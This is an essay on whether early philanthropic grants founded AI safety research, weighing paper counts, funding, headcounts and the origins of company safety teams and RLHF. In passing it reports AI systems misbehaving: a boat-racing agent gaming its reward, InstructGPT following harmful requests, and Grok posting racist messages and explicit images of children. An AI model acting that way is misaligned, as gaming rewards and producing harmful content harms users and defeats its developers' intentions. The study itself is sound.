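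The narrow counts are a fairer test because they measure something closer to what the donors wanted. If the grants founded the field, safety papers should have become more common at the main conferences well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 2019, four years after FLI's first awards, nine of the 2,701 papers accepted at the three conferences were about safety, or 0.3%. By 2022 the share had tripled, but only to 1%. Of all the safety papers in that count, 91% date from 2024 or later.

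The timing of the jump closely matches ChatGPT's release. Authors submit papers months before a conference, and the ICLR 2023 deadline had passed when ChatGPT appeared, so 2024 was the first year its full effect could appear at all three conferences. That year safety's share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. Preprints don't have this delay, and the number of safety preprints had already doubled in 2023.

Between 2019 and 2022, safety's share at the three conferences grew by about 42% a year. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached 3.9% in 2026 instead of 8.3%. But the 2019 figure rests on only nine papers. Measured from 2020, the share grew by only 16% a year and would have reached 1.8%. The trend from before ChatGPT can therefore account for between a fifth and a half of the present level, and the grants were only one cause of that trend.

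The definition exaggerates the jump, though. Silva and Oduro count an attack on an image classifier as reliability research and an attack on a language model as safety research. Someone who had studied such attacks since 2015 and switched to language models in 2023 would have been counted as a new safety researcher without changing subject. Consistent with this, work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while work on understanding them fell from 56% to 33%.

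### Two reasons the timing may mislead

Conference papers are a poor record of the early field, because much of its work was published elsewhere. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected preprints and posts from the Alignment Forum. They found fewer than 20 items in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022, all from before ChatGPT. These counts overstate the growth, because the forum opened only in 2018 and a post usually takes less work than a paper. Even so, the community the donors were funding had clearly grown before the field attracted wide interest.

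Several of the field's most productive researchers had received seed money. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the items in their collection into five subjects and listed the most prolific authors in each. Sergey Levine, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell were among the five most prolific on systems that act in an environment, and Jacob Steinhardt was the most prolific on systems such as language models. But the collection grew out of an existing list of safety research, so it favoured people the community already knew.

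The other difficulty is that training takes time. A student who began a doctorate on a 2017 grant would have finished around 2022 and been ready to supervise others just as ChatGPT drew many newcomers to the field. The grants may therefore have had their largest effect in the same years as ChatGPT, in which case annual totals could not separate the two effects. Separating them requires looking at who wrote the papers.

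### Who stood behind the papers

The team that counted papers at the three conferences also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found at least one of these names in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could get.

The number of papers therefore rose by 945. Papers with a listed name account for 145 of the increase, and the other 800, about 85%, came from people with no visible tie to the safety organisations or their donors. The team thinks it missed around a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that lowers the share only to 83%.

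Philanthropy's share is smaller still, because the list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for their own research. Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5% of the total and twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. They credit FLI in eight. Little of this can be seed money, because FLI's first grants ended in 2018, before any of the conferences in the count, and Open Philanthropy has made many grants since 2017.

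Both outsiders and the funded groups published more. Papers with a listed name rose from 5 to 150. In 2026, those papers alone made up about 1.3% of all accepted papers, a larger share than the whole safety field had in 2022.

### What acknowledgements leave out

Acknowledgements list a paper's funders, so they can miss seed funding that helped train its authors' teachers. If a student of Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT thanks only the National Science Foundation, the paper seems unconnected to the seed funding, even though Hadfield-Menell learned the subject in a laboratory that received it.

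Researchers also don't thank the funders of earlier work they build on. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 457 are about alignment training, which includes RLHF. A group in Beijing that improves RLHF, for example, would have no reason to mention that FLI once supported one of the people who developed it.

Searching for organisations also misses students who worked outside them. Steinhardt gave an example in his comments on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. As a doctoral student in 2019, Dan Hendrycks was first author of two papers on robustness. The database included the one with co-authors from DeepMind but left out the other, which had four times as many citations. Steinhardt thought both kinds of work deserved credit, but he accepted that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years without Hendrycks.

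Conference totals understate the kind of research that depends most on donors, because much research on catastrophic risk never reaches a conference. For 2020, the database lists 82 technical papers and 161 blog posts and similar items. By then, MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. In recent years, the three conferences have accepted only nine papers on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a system that may be trying to cause harm. Redwood Research developed that subject largely with philanthropic money.

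Outsiders contributed much less under the narrowest definition. The database excludes any paper that its authors would probably have written without worrying about extremely powerful AI. Organisations with a safety focus, including DeepMind and OpenAI, produced 73 of its 92 technical papers in 2019 and 50 of 82 in 2020. Those shares are too high because the compilers found many of the papers by asking the organisations for lists. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the groups around the early donors did most of the work on the donors' original worry, at least until 2020. Researchers elsewhere have since written most of the conference papers on the safety of language models.

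### Money and papers by subject

Grants do not seem to have driven the growth. If they had, the subjects with the most money should have grown fastest, but interpretability is the largest safety subject in both narrow counts and received little dedicated funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 79 grants from 2014 onwards, worth $764 million, and only about $1 million of that was specifically for interpretability. The subject has about 37 times as many preprints as would be expected from its funding.

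Agent foundations, by contrast, grew little despite its seed funding. MIRI, the main organization working on it, received $4.25 million in seed grants from Open Philanthropy. The ten conferences accepted about six papers on the subject in 2020 and about eight in 2025, while the total number of safety papers they accepted rose from 34 to 1,282.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the donors. A grant for a centre's general costs may pay for interpretability research without being labelled as such, and MIRI chose to keep its results private. Companies also pay for a good deal of interpretability research. Still, researchers mostly chose areas with new systems to study, and there was far more to study in language models than in the theory of ideal agents.

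On ETO's broad definition, the number of American AI safety papers grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest rate among the ten countries with the most papers. It grew by 365% in China and 1,481% in India, neither of which received any of the eight main seed grants. Both countries started from a lower base and expanded all kinds of AI research, so the figures are weak evidence about work on catastrophic risk. They do show that safety research in the broad sense could spread quickly where the early donors had spent almost nothing.

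### Governments and other payers

Governments now pay for a large part of the field. In the same list of grants, philanthropists account for $415 million and governments for $339 million, nearly all of it since 2023. The largest government sums are $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and related work, and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. Some of these sums are multi-year budgets that are not yet fully spent.

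Most of this government money arrived too late to cause the first jump in papers. Preprints doubled in 2023, the year the British institute opened. Governments were responding to the same technology as the researchers, although their money may have helped sustain the growth since.

The list probably leaves out the largest funders. Many of the 800 additional papers without a listed funder must have come from people on ordinary university salaries, general science grants or company payrolls, and nobody has added up that spending. For example, a professor can produce new safety research without a safety grant by moving two students from image recognition to the safety of language models.

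### How many people work in the field

A 2025 headcount put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The growth model used earlier to estimate the grants' head start also comes from the 2025 headcount.

These numbers are rough. The author found organisations with ordinary web searches and an AI search tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at Russell's Berkeley centre objected that the list omits academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, as well as many Chinese groups. The list gave the centre 10 people, while the researcher's estimate was 18. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

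The omissions are probably much larger than the double counting. Between 2022 and 2025 the technical headcount doubled, while safety papers at the three main conferences increased more than fifteenfold. The people on the list are unlikely to have become seven times as productive, so most of the additional papers must have come from researchers missing from the headcount. The acknowledgements also suggest this.

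The list does allow a rough estimate of how many people work in groups that grew out of the seed grants. Of about 620 technical staff in 2025, 74 were at OpenAI, at Russell's centre, or in groups founded or run by other lead recipients, such as Steinhardt and Yoshua Bengio. Another 76 were in groups started by recipients' students or junior colleagues, including METR and FAR AI. Together they made up about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest worked for organisations without these links to the grants, such as the AI Security Institute, with 50 people, and Anthropic, with 40.

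The estimate of a quarter could be too high, because it includes all of OpenAI's safety staff, whom the company might have hired without the grants. It could also be too low, because it leaves out people like Rohin Shah, who trained at the Berkeley centre and went on to DeepMind.

It is also unclear how many of the newcomers will stay. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who wrote safety or ethics papers between 2020 and 2025, and only 22% of them had written more than one. Many of the others had joined too recently to publish again. Some were probably students who wrote a single paper on a fashionable subject, and a lasting field can't rely on them.

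### A comparison with AI ethics

Research on AI ethics used the same technology and appeared at the same conferences as safety research, but it was growing years before the seed grants. Juric and colleagues found that the number of ethics papers had grown steadily since 2003 and very quickly since 2010. By 2020, according to Silva and Oduro, the ten conferences accepted 318 papers on ethics and 34 on safety. Discrimination was the largest ethics subject, and none of the main seed grants was primarily for research on it.

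Academics built a large literature on AI ethics without these particular donors, which supports the view that some kind of safety field would have arisen anyway. It doesn't show that a field can grow without money, because ethics researchers had their own grants and university posts. They could also study harm that was already happening. In 2016, when there was no superintelligence to test, a researcher could test whether a deployed system treated Black and white people differently.

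From 2020 to 2025, safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. This difference is hard to explain by the technology alone, because if ChatGPT had simply made researchers worry more about AI, ethics should have surged too.

Defenders of the grants can argue that safety research had an advantage because a small group had spent years working out what to ask about very capable systems. When those systems arrived, newcomers already had research questions and methods to work with. This is plausible, and it is the best evidence for the grants in the publication record.

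There are other explanations, however. Companies needed alignment training to sell chatbots, so they had a commercial reason to pay for a central part of safety research. Silva and Oduro's definition of safety also covers highly capable systems in particular, so more work falls under it whenever researchers turn to language models. Ethics was already an established subject, and a field with 5% of all papers can't increase its share thirteenfold as easily as one with 0.5%.

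AI safety and AI ethics aren't entirely separate fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both. Some researchers may have moved from ethics to safety as interest shifted, which would have slowed the growth of ethics while adding to that of safety.

Reliability research would be a closer comparison. It concerns similar technical problems, often in the same laboratories, but has less to do with the catastrophes that worried the seed donors. If it grew as sharply as safety research did in 2024, the new technology probably explains most of the jump. If safety research grew much faster, the questions and people that the early grants supported are more likely to be part of the explanation. The three-conference count includes both categories and its data are public, so anyone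 could make the comparison.

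## Why AI companies hired safety researchers

AI companies pay for a lot of safety research themselves, and some of it, such as alignment training, also helps them sell chatbots. They might therefore have set up safety teams even if no donor had funded the subject. But they may instead have done so because people from the donors' community joined the companies, founded them or persuaded their managers. In that case, the seed funding deserves some credit for the safety research that the companies pay for.

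### The first teams

DeepMind had a safety group by late 2016. Business Insider reported that Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined it, but could not find out when it began. The group's most senior supporter was Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who in 2011 had called AI his number one risk for the century.

OpenAI's safety team started with Dario Amodei, who joined in July 2016. A year later, he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the team had only two members, himself and Paul Christiano, and that a third would join in a few weeks. OpenAI then had about 55 staff.

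| Researcher | Company | Earlier work | Link to the seed funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, 2016 | Speech recognition at Baidu, then Google Brain | Adviser to Open Philanthropy and reviewer for FLI |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2017 | Doctorate at Berkeley | Led an FLI project |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind, 2016 | Doctorate at Harvard, engineering at Google | Co-founded FLI |
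| Jan Leike | DeepMind, 2016 | Research at FHI | FHI had FLI money |
| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind, 2016 | Doctorate at Cambridge | None known |

Four of the five had links to the donors or to a group the donors funded. But only Christiano had led a project with seed money, and his grant was $50,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. Universities and technology companies had paid for most of these people's training. The first teams drew much more clearly on the donors' circle than on their money.

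The founders' own beliefs explain these hires better than commercial need, which was slight. OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell. DeepMind had cut Google's electricity use but was best known for playing board games, and neither company had a chatbot serving customers. Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman had promised that safety would be a basic requirement, and Legg was worried about AI risk years before FLI made a grant. So the first teams would probably have existed without the grants.

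The companies' safety teams did depend on finding researchers. Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that DeepMind's safety team was most short of people with doctorates in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's university grants were funding doctoral students in that field, and some of the Berkeley centre's graduates later went to DeepMind. If companies wanted more safety researchers than they could find, training a few more would have made their teams larger or better, even if the idea of having such teams was the companies' own.

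### Dario Amodei's route to Anthropic

Amodei took a doctorate in biophysics before he moved into AI. He became interested in safety partly because ordinary products failed. A speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be nearly perfect for Americans but terrible for someone with an Indian accent. Google's photo software had labelled a picture of a Black person as a gorilla, apparently because most of the people in its training pictures were white. Amodei told Wiblin that he had known of the safety community's work for some time but found it too abstract to act on.

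By 2015 he was also advising Open Philanthropy, which helped put him on FLI's review panel. Two years later, Open Philanthropy thought, with little confidence, that its part in the round might have increased his engagement with AI safety. If so, that could be the round's most important effect, and it wouldn't appear in any list of grantees. But he was already close enough to the subject for Open Philanthropy to want his advice, so the panel can hardly have introduced him to it.

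In June 2016, while at Google, Amodei published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper describes five ways in which a learning system can cause an accident:

- It damages things its designers forgot to mention (side effects).
- It finds a way to score well without doing the job (reward hacking).
- It goes wrong because people can check only a little of what it does (limited supervision).
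- It tries something disastrous while learning (unsafe exploration).
- It meets conditions unlike its training and carries on with unjustified confidence (distributional shift).

A cleaning robot trained in factories, for example, might try to wash an office pet with soap. OpenAI soon had a real example of reward hacking in a boat-racing game where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's program found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there collecting points, never finishing the race.

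*Concrete Problems* is the clearest example of seed money and companies supporting the same work. An FLI grant supported Christiano's work on it, and Steinhardt also had FLI money. The acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, who would soon run Open Philanthropy's AI grants, for helpful discussions. But the other four authors worked at Google or OpenAI, so companies paid for most of the authors' time. The acknowledgements also thank Google Brain for encouraging them to publish.

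The paper was partly meant to persuade. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them calls it "almost a kind of political project" and remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. The founder thinks the paper's list of problems has not held up very well, but that it was important to get credible people from several institutions to sign the paper. Amodei similarly said in 2017 that most of his colleagues at OpenAI thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. If companies had already seen a commercial need for this research, it should have taken less persuasion.

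OpenAI may have wanted Amodei mainly for reasons other than his safety research. When it announced his hiring, it mentioned his speech recognition system before *Concrete Problems*. His sister Daniela had worked under Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, at the payments company Stripe, and says in *Building Anthropic* that she introduced the two men. OpenAI could easily have hired him through that connection even if FLI had never made a grant. It would still have had an employee who cared about safety and was senior enough to build a team.

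Amodei led that team until 2018 and then took charge of all of OpenAI's research. He led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 while running several groups on long-term safety, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*. Anthropic's founders say the research on making models larger began inside the safety team, which thought good forecasts of AI progress would make people take the risks seriously.

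He and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought it was putting products ahead of safety research, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. Most of Anthropic's first employees had worked together before, some of them on *Concrete Problems*, according to an interview that the Future of Life Institute published. Anthropic therefore started with founders who were already doing safety research, rather than adding safety researchers to an existing business.

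The community also influenced Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. Amodei and Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022. They considered stopping at a certain model size until researchers had solved particular safety problems, then settled on a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and precautions. Christiano worked out a version that any company could adopt, and Anthropic announced its own soon afterwards. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on the policy, so an FLI reviewer, an FLI grantee and the former head of Open Philanthropy have all shaped it. Commercial need does not easily explain a promise to hold back a product, though a reputation for caution may help Anthropic sell to nervous businesses.

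### How a model learns from comparisons

RLHF is a good test of the two explanations because it began in these safety teams and became part of nearly every chatbot. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. In chess the rule is easy to write, because a program can check who won. Nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or holding a conversation, but most people can tell when either is done well.

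Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike, Amodei and Legg among them, used that fact in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) runs in a loop:

1. The system acts, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip people pick.
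4. The system practises getting high scores from the predictor, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

The predictor turns its scores into a forecast of what the person will choose. If it gives clip A a total score of R(A) and clip B a total of R(B), then

probability that the person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clips A and B have equal scores, the predictor gives each a 50% chance of being picked. If A scores one point more than B, its chance is 73%, and with a lead of three points it is 95%. Training changes the scores a lot when the person picks a clip that had been given only a 5% chance, but very little when the person picks the favourite. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

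The predictor makes the method practical. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch, but people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. With about an hour of someone's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody had known how to describe in a reward function. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the method could fail if people stopped giving feedback too early, because the system could start behaving in ways the predictor hadn't been trained on, and the predictor would then score that behaviour confidently but wrongly.

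### Safety, usefulness or both

From the start, the motives were both practical and long-term. Christiano and colleagues wanted their method to make reinforcement learning useful for tasks that are hard to specify, and they also cited Bostrom's and Russell's worries about machines with the wrong objectives. Leike said the method would solve new practical problems in the short term and might eventually help people tell a very powerful AI what they value. According to jefftk's summary in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought the most valuable safety research also helps to solve problems that exist now.

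Other researchers already had the basic idea. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the approach of two papers by Riad Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting feedback comes largely from another 2012 paper. Those earlier systems handled only simple tasks. The 2017 team's main contribution was to make the approach work with deep learning, on robots with dozens of moving parts and on video games. They also noted that their method could count as a special case of the cooperative game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell had worked out under Russell. This links their work to FLI's money only loosely, because the research they built on most directly did not depend on that money.

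OpenAI next used comparisons to train language models, first to continue a text in a given style and then to write summaries. By 2019 university researchers had also used human feedback to improve machine translation and dialogue, and Böhm and colleagues had published a similar method for summaries.

The decisive step was InstructGPT. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI's alignment team hired about 40 contractors to help train it to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward predictor on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the model on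 about 31,000 requests from OpenAI's customers, using the predictor to score its answers.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When InstructGPT was the same size as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented facts, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

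InstructGPT was less impressive as a safety measure. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. Ouyang and colleagues say its compliance with harmful requests is perhaps its greatest limitation.

By this stage the commercial argument was strong. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that such training was a better investment than a larger model, at least for OpenAI's customers. They also had safety reasons. They described RLHF as a building block for controlling superhuman systems, and wanted to test alignment methods on something people used.

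Rivals were working on the same problem in different ways. Google's FLAN and another model, T0, learned to follow instructions from collections of public language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT, FLAN and T0 with a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. InstructGPT beat that model 73% of the time, FLAN 30% and T0 27%. The test favoured InstructGPT because the requests came from OpenAI's customers, as did much of InstructGPT's training data. Google had also built a chatbot, LaMDA, that used people's ratings to discard unsafe answers and choose the best of the rest. This provided much of what RLHF offers without the final stage of reinforcement learning.

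OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, in almost the same way as InstructGPT. The main change was to add conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. By then OpenAI was using this training method in a product, though people disagree about whether it did more to speed up AI or to make it safer.

Even without a safety community, companies would probably have found a way to make language models follow instructions by the early 2020s. Ouyang and colleagues remark that companies commonly train models on human data to suit their own purposes. Academics had published the idea of learning from comparisons, and Google had many of the components of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But someone still had to adapt the method from simulated robots to language models, during five years when it earned almost nothing, and the people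 who did were mostly safety researchers. They may have brought RLHF forward by a year or two, though a longer lead seems unlikely given how close Google was.

One of Anthropic's founders says in *Building Anthropic* that using RLHF on language models "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", because small models were not clever enough to learn from it. If so, a safety project led to the product. But the founder was speaking in hindsight, at a company whose identity rests on combining safety with large models. OpenAI also had investors from 2019, who had other reasons to want larger models.

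### Companies with weaker ties to the early community

Meta is an example of a large company with few links to the seed donors. Its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, worked mainly on present problems such as unfairness. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2. It had trained the chat version with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Four months after the release, Meta broke up the Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group that builds AI products. Meta's 2025 policy on dangerous models covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

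Meta therefore adopted the community's method but not its main worry. This roughly matches Andrew Critch's 2020 prediction that companies would look after preference learning because it helps them sell things. Meta is also limited evidence of what would have happened without the early community, since by 2023 it could copy a technique that OpenAI and DeepMind had spent years developing.

Daniela Amodei's career suggests another commercial reason for AI companies to hire safety staff. At Stripe, she had run trust and safety teams, which deal with fraud and abuse at internet companies. In *Building Anthropic*, the founders recall that after OpenAI had finished GPT-3, she asked her colleagues whether they had heard of trust and safety. Any company with millions of users needs such a team, whatever its managers think about superintelligence.

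In China, the government supplied much of the pressure. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to follow rules on what the chatbots may say, and many must pass a security assessment. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models for severe dangers and set up internal structures to manage them. DeepSeek's R1 model, released the next month, had a final round of training for "helpfulness and harmlessness". Anthropic's researchers had popularised those terms in 2021, so the early community's ideas reached China without its funding. Chinese developers disclose little about who does this work or when their teams began, which makes it hard to compare them with OpenAI or DeepMind.

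When Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which is more than its rivals usually do. This precaution matters more for Moonshot than for OpenAI because anyone can download Kimi's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Moonshot cannot then monitor how people use it. Moonshot had no known link to the seed grants, so its decision is good evidence that a company can take misuse seriously without one, though warnings about misuse were widespread by 2026.

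xAI is the awkward case for anyone who thinks ties to the early community produce careful companies. Musk, who paid for most of the 2015 round, founded it in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety became its safety adviser. Yet its chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) points out. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk worried about safety mainly when somebody else was in charge. The lawyer was paid to make Musk look bad, but Grok's record does suggest that a donor's concern about AI in 2015 was no guarantee of how he would run a company later.

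These few companies differ in size, country, law and management as well as in their ties to the seed donors, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of those ties. Still, companies with weak ties have done a fair amount to make chatbots obedient, inoffensive and harder to misuse. They seem to have done much less research on whether a system might deceive its makers or escape their control. If the early community changed what companies do, the change should be largest in research on deception and control.

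### Large teams that can disappear quickly

Company safety work grew quickly even before ChatGPT. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), published that October, estimated that large AI laboratories employed 300 safety researchers, up from fewer than 100 in the previous year's report. At the end of 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI together probably had about half a dozen. The 300 must include people doing a broad range of work, because another estimate put the whole technical field, including people outside companies, at about 300 in 2022. InstructGPT might explain some of the increase, since OpenAI was already selling access to models trained by its alignment team.

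By 2026, authors from Google DeepMind had contributed to 107 of the safety papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019, authors from OpenAI to 74 and authors from Anthropic to 51. Companies also do a lot of testing that they never publish as conference papers. The seed donors could not have paid for anything close to this much work.

But a company can close a team whenever its managers choose. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also listed eight more departures by August.

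Rosie Campbell worked on a separate OpenAI team that studied how ready the world was for very powerful AI. She testified in Musk's lawsuit that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and the superalignment team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She was probably wrong about when the superalignment team closed, since according to news reports OpenAI broke it up in May of that year, within days of the resignations. OpenAI offered members of both teams the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and left.

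Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu, who all co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had left OpenAI by August 2024, but the company kept training its models with RLHF because its products depended on it. They did not yet depend on the superalignment team's research. Commercial need seems to protect safety work that improves current products and to leave the rest dependent on whoever runs the company.

The researchers' careers in the field have been more durable than their teams. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, although Schulman stayed only a few months. In 2016, a safety researcher who fell out with DeepMind could have gone to OpenAI, a university or a small nonprofit. Now several companies compete for such researchers. That helps the field keep them, but most of these companies are competing with each other to develop AI, and a slump in AI investment or a change in executives' priorities could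 affect them all at once.

### Records that could settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be hiring records that DeepMind and OpenAI could release: the emails from 2015 and 2016 in which someone first proposed a safety team, and the shortlists for the team's first jobs. The early safety community was replaceable if the proposal came from managers worried about unreliable products and the shortlists included good candidates from ordinary machine learning, but not if nobody outside the community applied.

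A wider test would record who had previously employed, taught and funded the first 20 safety researchers at each large company. If the founding view is right, most came from funded groups, at least until about 2020, and companies without such recruits started later or stuck to product safety. Under the commercial view, most would instead have come from product teams, or from university laboratories with no link to the donors. Meta's and Moonshot's records would be especially useful, because little is known about where their safety staff came from.

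OpenAI's internal requests for computing and contractors between 2017 and 2022 would help establish whether its work on RLHF depended on its safety researchers. They should show which team asked, what reason it gave and who approved the money. OpenAI would probably have reached InstructGPT without those researchers if product managers were asking for models that follow instructions before the alignment team offered to build one. But if the alignment team had to argue for years to keep the project going, the people from the seed-funded community made a real difference.
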